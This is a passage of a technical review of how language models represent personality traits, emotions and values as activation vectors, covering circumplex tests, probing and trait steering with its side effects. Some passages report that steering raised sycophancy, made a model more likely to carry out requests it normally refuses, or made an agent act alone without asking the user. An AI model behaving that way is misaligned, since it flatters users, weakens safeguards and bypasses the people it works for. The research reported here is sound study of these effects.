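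A low average cosine does not mean that every pair of traits is nearly independent, because positive and negative values cancel out. Li and colleagues found that neuroticism pointed away from conscientiousness and extraversion. If, for example, its cosines with the other four traits were all −0.30 and the remaining six cosines were all 0.35, the average would be 0.09. Replacing neuroticism with its opposite, emotional stability, would raise the average to 0.33 without changing the underlying structure.

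Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used a different method, called linear probing. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger. They then recorded the model's activations as it answered other questions in character, and looked for the direction w that best predicted each trait score:

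score = w·activation + b

The directions for different traits were nearly perpendicular. They also separated adjectives at the high and low ends of each trait, so they captured more than the questionnaire's wording. They were less reliable for controlling the model's behavior. Adding the extraversion direction changed which statements the model selected to describe itself, but the effect disappeared when the prompt included a description of a character.

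The directions along which the activations varied most, however, tended to coincide for different traits and were nearly perpendicular to the predictive directions. Frising and Balcells therefore left open whether personality consists of several independent factors or one shared structure with small deviations. Independent factors and a shared structure may coexist, since playing any character could change the activations in the same way, and a probe wouldn't pick up that change if it didn't help to predict a particular trait.

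The method may also partly explain the right angles between the probes. Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score before fitting each direction. Ten questions with five possible answers each allow only 41 different scores, while the activations have thousands of dimensions, so many directions can fit the scores perfectly. Random differences in the fit tend to push the angles between traits toward 90°.

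Separate probes can work well whatever the angle between them. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) trained one probe for warmth and another for competence, and both recovered the intended impressions better than a simple word-based classifier. But these were impressions of the user who wrote a message, not the model's own traits, and competence differs from dominance.

Whether the traits form a circle or lie along independent axes depends on the traits between extraversion and agreeableness, so even an exact right angle between those two would not settle the question. For example, "domineering" was a blend of high extraversion and low agreeableness in Hofstee and colleagues' ratings of people. If a model's vector for this trait had the same proportions and lay entirely in the plane of the two traits, its cosines with them would be 0.83 and −0.56, and the squares of these cosines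 add up to 1.

If the cosines were half as large, their squares would sum to 0.25, so three-quarters of the squared length of the "domineering" vector would lie outside the plane. If "domineering" and the other apparent mixtures each had one large cosine and one of zero, the traits would have a simple structure. Measuring only the Big Five vectors cannot distinguish these cases.

### Traits from all round the circle

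The closest match to the necessary sample comes from an early study. Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024), in *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, made vectors for 179 traits in an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B. They compared answers given with a trait instruction to answers given without one. Opposite traits therefore had the same neutral baseline and did not become mirror images automatically. Their list includes words that fit every octant:

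| Angle | Traits that fit the octant |
|---|---|
| 0° | amiable, friendly |
| 45° | outgoing, extroverted |
| 90° | assertive, confident |
| 135° | arrogant, vindictive |
| 180° | unsympathetic, indifferent |
| 225° | introverted, loner |
| 270° | submissive, timid |
| 315° | humble, modest |

Allbert and colleagues ranked the traits by their cosine similarity to each principal component. The second component had cosines of 0.77 with "amiable" and 0.76 with "outgoing", but −0.56 with "loner" and −0.63 with "unsympathetic". The third had cosines of 0.59 with "timid" and 0.52 with "modest", but −0.56 with "bold" and −0.61 with "vengeful".

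If the axes of the interpersonal circle are turned by about 22°, the words at all four ends match these lists surprisingly well. One axis would then run from 22° (between amiable and outgoing) to 202° (between cold and withdrawn), and the other from 292° (between timid and modest) to 112° (between dominant and arrogant).

Principal components are always perpendicular, so the right angle between these components is not evidence. The rankings show only the extremes of each component, so we can't tell from them whether traits such as "assertive" lie between the axes, where a circle would put them. "Analytical" and "logical" are near the unsociable end of the sociable component, so it covers more than manner toward other people. The strongest component separates careless traits, such as "neglectful", from competent ones, such as "strategic thinker". This distinction is unrelated to the circle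 and again looks partly evaluative.

The instructions may also have created some of the overlap. The instruction for "introverted" is to speak in a reserved manner and avoid large gatherings, so the "introverted" vector should resemble those for "reserved" and "solitary" even if the model doesn't normally connect the traits.

Allbert and colleagues also sorted the traits into 20 clusters using k-means. This method produces as many clusters as the researcher requests, even from points spread evenly around a ring, so the clusters alone don't show that the traits have a simple structure.

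Researchers have looked for circles among vectors for other concepts, such as emotions, but none of these studies of roles and traits both samples traits from all around the interpersonal circle and applies circumplex tests to their vectors. Allbert and colleagues' list could supply the traits for such a test. Lu and colleagues' list also covers much of the circle, including "gregarious", "dominant", "arrogant", "callous" and "accommodating".

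The Assistant Axis could hide the opposition between two equally desirable traits, such as "gregarious" and "reserved", just as approval can hide it in people's ratings. The test would therefore need to compare the angles between trait vectors before and after removing the axis.

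## Circles measured inside models: emotions and other concepts

Researchers have looked for circles among models' vectors for emotions, days, months and moral values. Emotions are the closest of these to personality. In 1980 the psychologist James Russell arranged emotions around a circle with two axes, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or calm it makes a person). Joy, for example, is pleasant and activated, while sadness is unpleasant and calm.

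### 27 emotions in three models

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for Russell's circle in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. They used a public collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled as neutral or with any of 27 emotions, and kept only those with a single label. Each emotion's vector is the average activation at the last token of its comments, minus the average for neutral comments, so opposite emotions do not automatically get opposite vectors.

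To find the axes, the researchers asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, from −1 to 1. They reduced the vectors to their principal components and used regression to find the combination of components that best predicted each set of ratings. They then made the two combinations perpendicular and used them as the valence and arousal axes. "Recovery" in the table is the correlation between the vectors' positions on an axis and the ratings. "Circularity" is how round the layout is.

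| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence recovery | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Arousal recovery | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Circularity | 4.08 | 3.13 | 2.76 |

Valence is a major direction. In Llama, the first principal component correlated with it at up to 0.89. No single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. The higher figures in the table are weaker evidence than they appear, because a regression on many components can fit 27 ratings quite well by chance. With ten components, ordinary regression would explain on average 10/26 of the variance in random ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.62.

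In a harder test, Sun and colleagues turned to new words, projecting Llama's activations for 44,728 English words onto the axes and comparing the positions with human ratings. The correlation reached 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, perhaps because arousal depends more on context. The arousal axis also depended on whether the ratings came from the model or from people. When the researchers used human ratings, the cosine between the old and new axes stayed above 0.90 for valence, but for arousal they report only that it stayed above 0.65, which allows an angle of up to 49°.

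Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the regression is bound to produce axes that match how the model rates the 27 words. They add that the vectors come from separate texts, so the method does not strictly guarantee a circle. This is true, but high recovery means that the vectors must be arranged much like the ratings, whatever shape the ratings form.

### How round the emotion circle is

Circularity is the vectors' mean distance from the centre of the best-fitting circle, divided by the standard deviation of those distances. It is the reciprocal of the Fisher test's value, so a perfect ring scores infinity. But points that form no ring at all also get a respectable score. In a two-dimensional normal cloud with a standard deviation of 1 on each axis, the mean distance from the centre is √(π/2) and the mean squared distance is 2, so the circularity is

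√(π/2) / √(2 − π/2) = 1.91

In a uniformly filled disc with a radius of 1, the mean distance is 2/3 and the mean squared distance is 1/2, which gives

(2/3) / √(1/2 − 4/9) = 2.83

Qwen3 14B's score of 2.76 is therefore no higher than a filled disc's. The score for 27 random points from a disc has a standard error of about 0.45, so Qwen3 8B's 3.13 is not clearly higher either. Only Llama's 4.08 is. The three scores come from different layers (5, 6 and 24), and picking the roundest of many layers would raise them further.

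Fitting the centre also raises the score, sometimes by a lot. Suppose the emotions form a V, spread evenly along two straight arms from (0, 0) to (−1, 1) and (1, 1). A least-squares fit puts the centre of the circle at (0, 1), between the tips of the arms. The emotions' distances from this centre range from 0.71 to 1, with a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.09. The circularity is 9.1, more than twice Llama's score, even though the top half of the circle is empty.

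Llama's own ratings of the emotion words look more like two groups than a ring. No emotion has a valence between −0.30 and 0.50, and only sadness and disappointment have negative arousal. Measured around the average of all 27 ratings, no emotion falls in the 112° between curiosity and surprise or the 87° between disappointment and relief. A word for pleasant calm, such as "content", would fill the second gap, but the list has none. Even so, the ratings have a circularity of 3.8 around their average, so Llama's 4.08 could come largely from which words were chosen and how the model rated them.

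Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used the same collection of comments and found a V in other models. They measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a simple classifier could tell their activations apart, then drew the two-dimensional map that best preserved these distances. In Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, the neutral comments were near the point of the V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. A larger Llama model gave a similar map. Psychologists increasingly use the same layout for human emotions, because intense pleasure and intense displeasure both tend to involve high arousal.

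The map also left out much of the variation. In Gemma, the differences among 20 emotions were spread over about 17 effective dimensions, close to the maximum of 19. The distance measure may account for some of this. The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time on average, which makes most of the distances similar, and 20 equidistant points always need 19 dimensions. But Choi and Weber report that their main findings also held for cosine distances. A V shape fits both their maps and Llama's ratings at least as well as a circle does.

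### Steering at twelve angles

Sun and colleagues also steered Llama in 12 directions, 30° apart, while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts. A separate model scored the answers for valence and arousal on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the largest changes they report along the axes:

| Direction | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (pleasant) | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| 90° (activated) | about 0 | +0.50 |
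| 180° (unpleasant) | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| 270° (calm) | about 0 | −0.16 |

The valence column matches what a circle predicts. In the arousal column, the first and third values should be zero and the other two should be equal and opposite. Instead, arousal rose by an average of 0.26 across the four directions, and steering toward pleasantness raised it as much as steering toward arousal did. The researchers attribute this to strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant language both sounding activated, which also produces a V. Strong steering also damaged the text. On another set of prompts, 84% to 94% of the answers were abnormal when the model was steered toward unpleasantness at the highest strength.

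The same axes affected sycophancy, which Sun and colleagues measured as the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model chose the answer the user had said they favoured. Lowering arousal at a strength of 0.30 reduced this share from 78% to 61% on political questions, from 97% to 84% on questions about language research, and from 69% to 65% on philosophy. Raising arousal increased it to 84% on political questions and, at a strength of 0.25, to 71% on philosophy. Steering along random directions had almost no effect, so the change did not come just from disturbing the model. Higher arousal also made the model more likely to carry out requests it would normally refuse.

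The effect of valence was less consistent. Lowering it reduced sycophancy on the political questions by 31 points, to 47%, compared with a 17-point drop for arousal. If sycophancy had a fixed position on the emotion circle, these drops would put it at about 29°, and more positive steering should increase it. On the language research questions, though, more positive steering reduced it by 12 points, and more negative steering reduced it by 6. A ceiling effect can't explain the first of these drops, because a ceiling only prevents a rise. Sycophancy therefore has no single angle on these axes, even in Llama, the only model for which the paper gives sycophancy figures.

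### 171 emotions in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found similar axes without fitting them to ratings. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of differences between the stories unrelated to emotion.

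The first principal component of the resulting vectors accounted for 26% of the variation and the second for 15%. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated at 0.81 with the pleasantness ratings and the second at 0.66 with the arousal ratings. The first two components of 171 unrelated vectors of equal length would account for only about 1% of the variation, so the 41% here is strong evidence of shared structure, although the other 59% lies outside the plane of these two components.

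Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results "coarsely" reproduce the human circle, and they expect that much simpler models of word meaning would show something similar. They do not measure how evenly the emotions are spread around the centre, and correlations with two axes would be just as high if the emotions formed a V. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a philosophical paper, questions whether the first axis, which correlates with valence, actually plays the role of valence in the model's behaviour.

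The same study found separate vectors for the emotions of the person speaking and those of the other person in the conversation. The two sets were nearly at right angles, but the pattern of similarities among the emotions was much the same in both. So a model can contain the same arrangement in more than one set of directions. For interpersonal traits, vectors from a model's own warm or dominant answers may therefore not show how it represents warmth or dominance in the user.

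### Why weekdays and months form circles

The clearest circles in language models represent days of the week and months of the year. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions and examined the activations that each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days and months arranged in order around circles. Altering these activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day is two days after Monday.

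Engels and colleagues call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation of the axes splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A ring can't be split into independent parts because its coordinates depend on each other, even if they are uncorrelated. On a ring with a radius of 1, for example, an x of 0.6 leaves only two possible values of y, 0.8 and −0.8. A normally distributed cloud of points can always be split, because some pair of axes makes its coordinates independent.

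This requirement differs from that of a circumplex. Like the people in the Personality Project's simulation, a model's characters could form a normally distributed cloud even if its traits lay all around the circle. Failing Engels and colleagues' test would therefore not be evidence against the interpersonal circle.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where the calendar circles come from. How often two months appear near each other in text, compared with what their separate frequencies would predict, depends almost entirely on the interval between them. The researchers prove that a simple model that learns word vectors from these counts will give a month at angle x in the year the coordinates

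(a₁ cos x, a₁ sin x, a₂ cos 2x, a₂ sin 2x, …)

The first pair of coordinates is a circle, and the later pairs add ripples. The dot product of two months that are an angle θ apart is then

a₁² cos θ + a₂² cos 2θ + …

This is the same form as Browne's model of a circumplex, apart from the constant term. It also means that items in a perfect circular order need not lie in a plane. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months weakens roughly exponentially as the interval between them grows. For many evenly spaced items with this pattern, the first circle accounts for at most 6/π², or about 61%, of the variation. A similar figure for interpersonal traits would rule out the exact cosine rule but not a regular circular order.

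The circle of months remained even after the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because many other words also vary with the season. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend this explanation to other kinds of symmetry and use it to explain why language models represent celestial objects on a sphere.

Trait words could form a circle for the same reason if how strongly they are associated in text depended only on the angle between them. This seems less likely for traits than for months. Writers often mention opposite traits together, as in "dominant or submissive". People also approve of some traits more than others, so a person described as warm is more likely to attract other compliments, whereas no month has a comparable advantage.

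Even a real ring may not be continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama 3.1 8B's activation for a weekday around the ring in equal steps. When they did this in an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. The output changed more smoothly when they did it in a late layer, probably because little processing remained.

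Gupta and colleagues then looked for positions between the days. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, but mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3°. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Sentences that left it unclear which of two days was meant moved the activation toward the centre of the ring, not around it. They warn that weekdays may be unusual because they are separate categories. Still, an engineer who steered a model to 22° on the interpersonal circle, between "warm" and "gregarious", would need to check that the result was a blend of the two.

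### Schwartz's circle of values

For values, psychologists already have a theory that specifies the expected order. Shalom Schwartz proposed that basic human values form a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. According to *Whose Values?* (2025), the original theory distinguished ten values using a questionnaire that 9,140 students and teachers answered in 20 countries. A later version has 19 values, which Schwartz treats as a continuum, like the colours on a colour wheel.

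Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested this circle in language models using 20 values placed 18° apart. They made a vector for each value by comparing answers that expressed it with neutral ones, subtracted the average vector from each, and calculated the cosine for each of the 190 pairs. The table gives the rank correlation between these cosines and the cosines expected from the circle in Qwen3.5 9B, before and after it was trained to follow instructions.

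| How the vectors were made | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Two other methods based on activations | 0.27 and 0.40 | 0.21 and 0.20 |
| Three methods that aim directly at the output | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The best result supports the predicted order only loosely. The ordinary correlation was also 0.51, so the circle explained about 26% of the variation in the cosines. Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³, which exaggerates the certainty because the 190 pairs come from only 20 vectors. A randomization test would give a fairer p-value.

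The methods that directly target the model's output steered it about as well as the others, but their vectors showed almost no circle. Successful steering is therefore not evidence that the vectors form a circle, and finding no circle in one set of vectors doesn't show that the model lacks one. The choice of method may matter in practice, because the methods that reproduced the circle better also had more predictable side effects. With these methods, steering toward one value tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones.

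Instructions that name a value could create some of the pattern by themselves. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) therefore compared two sets of vectors for Schwartz's ten original values in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. One set came from answers given under an instruction to prioritise a value, and the other from answers to ordinary user questions without that instruction. The sets partly overlapped, and the relations between the vectors matched those in Schwartz's theory, so the instructions alone are less likely to have produced the circle. However, another language model classified which answers expressed each value, so how it interpreted the values may also have shaped the vectors.

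### From emotions to interpersonal traits

A circle of emotions does not imply a circle of interpersonal traits, because the definition of a circumplex does not connect one circle to another. How two circles relate has to be measured, and Yik and Russell studied this in people for Wiggins's interpersonal circle and the circle of emotions. Even two circles of personality adjectives, Wiggins's and the one Saucier and colleagues found, share only the dominance axis.

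Llama's emotion ratings show why valence and arousal cannot replace warmth and dominance. Anger and fear are only 4° apart around the neutral point, and love and pride are 3° apart. But angry people are more likely to confront others, whereas frightened people are more likely to give way. Love also involves more warmth than pride does. Sun and colleagues note that psychologists recognise dominance as a third dimension of emotion, which their two axes leave out.

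Suppose that warmth has a cosine of 0.5 with valence and 0 with arousal, and that dominance is at right angles to both. A trait at angle θ on the interpersonal circle would have a valence of 0.5 cos θ and an arousal of 0, so the circle would collapse into a line on the emotion plane. "Gregarious" (45°) and "unassuming" (315°) would both fall at 0.35, although they are at right angles on the interpersonal circle. In this case, we could not learn how dominance relates to the other traits from even a perfect circle of emotions.

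The finding that arousal raises sycophancy therefore doesn't show where sycophancy belongs on the interpersonal circle. Arousal might increase agreement by making the model act enthusiastic and outgoing, which would suggest a position near 45°, or anxious to please, which would suggest one near 315°. Measuring warmth and dominance in the steered answers would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could also make emotion vectors and interpersonal trait vectors from the same layer of one model and calculate how much of each trait vector lies in the valence–arousal plane.

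## Steering experiments: what else moves when one trait is pushed

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found that three traits each rose and fell steadily with the strength of steering. Developers also need to know how steering one trait affects the others. If traits lie on independent axes, the others should not change, whereas if they lie on a circle, each should change in proportion to the cosine of its angle to the steered trait. The effects measured so far fit neither prediction well.

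### Side effects as large as the intended ones

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, measured all the Big Five traits each time they steered one. They used a Llama and a Mistral model, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models answered interview questions from a Big Five questionnaire twice, once while being pushed toward a trait and once while being pushed equally hard away from it. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5. The effect on each trait is the difference between its two ratings, so it can't exceed 4 points.

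The original vectors overlapped, and the researchers tried five ways of reducing the overlap. Most of these subtract from each vector d some of what it shares with another:

new dᵢ = dᵢ − β (dᵢ·dⱼ) dⱼ

Setting β to 0.5 removes half the overlap. The strictest method adjusts all five vectors at once so that every pair is exactly 90° apart. Each cell of the table lists the effect on the steered trait, followed by the largest effect on any other trait.

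| Trait steered | Llama, original | Llama, perpendicular | Mistral, original | Mistral, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1; neuroticism −3.5 | 2.9; neuroticism −3.0 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.1; agreeableness 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9; neuroticism −2.9 | 2.9; agreeableness 2.6 | 2.2; neuroticism −2.0 | 2.4; agreeableness 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0; neuroticism −3.1 | 3.0; neuroticism −2.5 | 3.1; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.0 |
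| Agreeableness | 3.3; conscientiousness 2.8 | 3.7; neuroticism −3.1 | 2.7; neuroticism −3.3 | 2.8; neuroticism −2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1; agreeableness −3.1 | 3.2; agreeableness −3.1 | 0.7; extraversion −1.2 | −0.1; extraversion −1.1 |

Steering the Mistral model's extraversion changed its agreeableness more than its extraversion. Making the vectors perpendicular reduced the largest side effect only a little, from an average of 3.1 to 2.9 points in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Mistral. Measuring only the largest of four side effects exaggerates the problem, but the average over all of them is also high. With perpendicular vectors, the average side effect was 69% as large as the average intended effect in Llama, and the same in Mistral excluding neuroticism, which its own vector failed to change.

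The text also became less fluent. For extraversion in Llama, fluency fell from 4.9 to 3.8 out of 5 when the researchers steered toward the trait, and from 4.3 to 3.6 when they steered away. The 4.9 and 4.3 come from an earlier paper, so other differences between the experiments may account for some of the fall.

These results probably come from very few answers. Almost every number in the full tables is a multiple of 1/8, 1/9 or 1/10, and the denominator matches the number of questions about the steered trait in the standard 44-item Big Five questionnaire. The models therefore seem to have answered only those questions, and the judge apparently rated the same answers for all five traits. When extraversion was steered, for example, the judge would have estimated agreeableness from eight answers about traits such as being talkative or reserved.

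### Why perpendicular vectors can have linked effects

A right angle between two vectors doesn't guarantee separate effects, because behaviour also depends on how later layers use the activations. Let g be the direction in which a small change raises agreeable behaviour fastest. Steering along an extraversion vector v at strength α changes agreeableness by roughly

α (g·v)

This is zero if v is perpendicular to g, but the researchers made v perpendicular to the agreeableness vector, which may point in a different direction from g. Suppose the extraversion vector is (1, 0), the agreeableness vector is (0, 1) and g is (0.6, 0.8). The trait vectors are perpendicular, yet steering extraversion raises agreeableness three-quarters as much as steering agreeableness does (0.6 versus 0.8).

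Perpendicular vectors can also share a component in another direction. Suppose the five vectors, with neuroticism reversed, all have cosines of 0.5 with one another. Each then has a cosine of 0.77 with their average. After the strictest method makes them perpendicular, each still has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with that average. If the average direction makes a model generally more pleasant, all five perpendicular vectors will still do so, though less strongly. In this example, each new vector has a cosine of 0.91 with its original, which is consistent with Bhandari and colleagues' report that the perpendicular vectors kept 83% to 94% of the original signal. Subtracting the average from every vector would remove the shared component, but the vectors would then have cosines of −0.25 with one another.

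In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a Qwen model while it worked on tasks with tools such as web search. The vectors for eagerness to use tools and for taking risks were almost orthogonal (cosine −0.02), but both made the model ask the user for help less often, by 0.60 and 0.51 standard deviations respectively. With the first vector, the model replaced many of its questions with web searches, while with the second it did nothing in 70% of tasks.

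Frising and Balcells suggest another possibility, that a trait may occupy several dimensions instead of one. Two traits could then overlap in some dimensions even if their average directions were at right angles.

### A much smaller side effect in PERSONA

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *PERSONA*. They made vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait in Qwen2.5 7B and described them as approximately orthogonal. They used the version of the usual method published in *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model writes five pairs of opposing instructions, forty questions and a scoring guide for each trait.

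Some of the vectors are far from perpendicular. "Calm" has a cosine of 0.75 with "dependable" and −0.71 with "careless", and "outgoing" has a cosine of 0.64 with "careless". Feng and colleagues attribute these overlaps to stereotypes in the training text.

The claim that side effects are small depends mainly on two tests. The first test steered the model toward "nervous", which has a cosine of 0.60 with "careless". On a scale from 0 to 100, nervousness rose from 13.0 to 96.8 and carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2, so the side effect was 18% as large as the main one. The second test kept a push toward "outgoing" constant and varied a push toward "compassionate". Extraversion changed by only 1.9 points over the whole range. But agreeableness itself changed by only 13.1 points, because the model was already very agreeable, so the test had little chance of finding a large side effect.

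Bhandari and colleagues report results for the same pairs of traits. In Llama, with perpendicular vectors, steering neuroticism lowered conscientiousness by 77% as much as it raised neuroticism. Steering agreeableness changed extraversion by 66% as much as it changed agreeableness in Llama and 80% as much in Mistral, compared with about 15% in *PERSONA*. The two studies therefore got different results even for the same traits, and they differ in several ways that could affect the results.

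| | Bhandari and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the vectors | Existing texts labelled high or low in a trait | The model's own answers under opposing instructions |
| Activations used | Last token, combined across layers | Average over the answer, at one layer |
| Where they steered | Usually two layers, one chosen for each prompt | Layer 20 |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini, from 1 to 5 | GPT-4.1-mini, from 0 to 100 |
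| Side effects measured | All 20 pairs of traits | A few selected pairs |

For the first method, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* built the vectors from 5,000 high and 5,000 low texts per trait, then projected all five into a shared low-dimensional space to reduce noise. The projection could have strengthened whatever the traits had in common. But removing the overlap later barely reduced the side effects, so the angles between the vectors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

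The effect of steering depends on the layer. When Feng and colleagues steered toward "careless" at the same strength in different layers, the score was 15.6 at layer 15, 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25. They did not measure the nervousness side effect at other layers, so it could be larger there.

The scales may matter more. An unsteered model scores almost zero for carelessness, and nervous answers can seem less conscientious without seeming careless. Bhandari and colleagues' conscientiousness scale would register that drop, but a carelessness scale might not.

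The choice of judge model seems less important for the main effects. In *PERSONA*, judges from three companies gave almost the same scores, and on 200 answers the main judge's ratings correlated at 0.91 on average with those of three human experts. However, the experts rated each answer only for the trait that the researchers had steered, so their agreement with the main judge doesn't show whether the judges distinguish between traits.

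Testing both sets of vectors on one model, with the same questions and judge, would distinguish between these explanations. Until then, the 18% result, which comes from one pair of traits in one model, can't be used to estimate side effects in general.

### The circle against general approval

Extraversion and agreeableness are the two Big Five traits that lie mainly in the plane of the interpersonal circle. They are at right angles, so steering one should leave the other unchanged whether traits form a circle or lie along independent axes. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiments with perpendicular vectors, steering extraversion changed agreeableness by 1.3 points in Llama and 3.0 in Mistral, and steering agreeableness changed extraversion by 2.4 and 2.2. *PERSONA*'s small effect for this pair fits both arrangements, so it doesn't favour either.

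With few exceptions, steering toward a desirable trait raised the other desirable traits and lowered neuroticism, and steering toward neuroticism lowered the desirable traits. With perpendicular vectors, 38 of the 40 side effects across the two models followed this pattern. The two exceptions were in Llama, where steering toward either conscientiousness or extraversion lowered the other. In Mistral, the neuroticism vector lowered all four desirable traits but left neuroticism itself almost unchanged.

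An evaluative factor predicts this pattern. With neuroticism reversed, a single pattern of traits rising together accounts for about 88% of the sum of squares in Llama's table of effects and 94% in Mistral's. If steering changed each of the five traits equally strongly and had no effect on the others, the figure would be 20%. Bhandari and colleagues describe the changes as movement along a broader "social axis", but conscientiousness is not especially social. In the earlier experiments, steering either model toward the undesirable end of a trait also always produced less fluent text than steering it toward the desirable end.

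Approval doesn't explain every effect of steering. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) found that steering a model toward agreeableness improved its performance on cooperative tasks but slightly impaired it on tasks that required acting for itself. The circle predicts such a trade-off. If agreeableness sits at 336.5°, Yik and Russell's average estimate, raising it by one unit should lower dominance by 0.40. The same study found that steering toward openness improved performance on creative tasks but harmed it on tasks about managing responsibilities.

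Feng and colleagues also tested whether steering changed how often a model carried out harmful requests. The unsteered model did so 25.3% of the time. Steering toward "inventive" raised this to 29.8%, and steering toward "nervous" lowered it to 21.1%. If everything moved along one axis from bad to good, inventiveness should have made the model safer and nervousness less safe. The differences are small, but they suggest that trait ratings alone could mislead a developer about safety.

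Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, steered Big Five traits in 14 models and found that steering one trait changed others. The pattern of these changes did not match the human metatraits of stability and plasticity, so steering need not reproduce the structure of human personality.

A proper test of the circle would steer with a vector for each of the eight octants and measure all eight traits each time, giving 64 effects. If the traits form a circle, the effect should be strongest on the steered trait, fall to zero at 90° and reverse at 180°. A general factor would raise all the effects together, as in the formula for questionnaires, but the difference between 0° and 180° would remain. An evaluative factor would make assertiveness and warmth rise together and arrogance fall, even though arrogance is next to assertiveness on the circle.

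### The judge's own halo

A judge can also make traits appear linked. A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of someone influences ratings of separate qualities. For example, GPT-4o-mini may have rated an answer as more organised because it was friendly.

A simple model shows how strong this bias would have to be. Suppose steering really changes only one of the five traits, and the judge's rating of each trait mixes the truth with the average of all five, giving the average a weight of h. The ratio of each apparent side effect to the apparent main effect is then

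h / (5 − 4h)

To produce the observed 69%, h would have to be about 0.92, meaning the judge hardly distinguished the traits. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo in 12 language models that scored essays by correlating each model's ratings of different qualities after adjusting for real differences between the essays. The average correlation was 0.26. In two sets of essays that allowed a direct comparison between models and people, no model had a larger halo than the more biased human rater.

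This makes an almost total halo effect seem unlikely when a text provides evidence for each quality. But answers to questions about talkativeness may provide hardly any evidence of conscientiousness, so the judge would have to guess from its general impression. The halo effect could therefore be much stronger in Bhandari and colleagues' experiment than with essays.

Their results also contain evidence against a pure halo. One of their methods removes overlap from the vectors one at a time, and in Llama it reversed the effect of the conscientiousness vector. Steering with that vector lowered conscientiousness by 3.0 points and raised extraversion by 2.3, but changed the other three traits by no more than 0.2. The judge could evidently rate the same answer very differently on separate traits.

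Some of the links between traits also appear in the model's answers. In their earlier study, Bhandari and colleagues steered Llama away from conscientiousness and asked how it would approach an essay. It proposed playing video games instead and added, "I hate writing essays! They're stupid!" A human reader would probably find this answer disagreeable and upset as well as unconscientious.

Researchers can reduce the halo by having the judge rate one trait at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did for its main results. Using several judge models is less of a safeguard. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that language models share biases, so they can agree and still be wrong. The language models' ratings of a model's behaviour matched the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the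 same behaviour did not.

Yap avoided the need for a judge by recording which tools the model used. The autonomy vector reduced questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Surprisingly, the deference vector also made the model ask less and act more. Yap concluded that all five vectors mainly changed one "agency axis", from asking the user to acting alone. This shows that linked effects can occur without a halo, but it is weaker evidence for a single axis than it seems. Yap scored a task as deferential if the model asked the user anything and as autonomous otherwise, so the two scores had to be opposites. The deference vector also came from prompts about following instructions literally and not challenging the user, and a model with those habits might well ask fewer questions.

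Judges can be wrong even about the trait that researchers steer. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, a vector for forgiveness made a model's answers sound more forgiving to the judge, but in a game about trust the model sent less money to a player who had betrayed it. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended small, cautious payments.

### Pushing toward a trait and away from it

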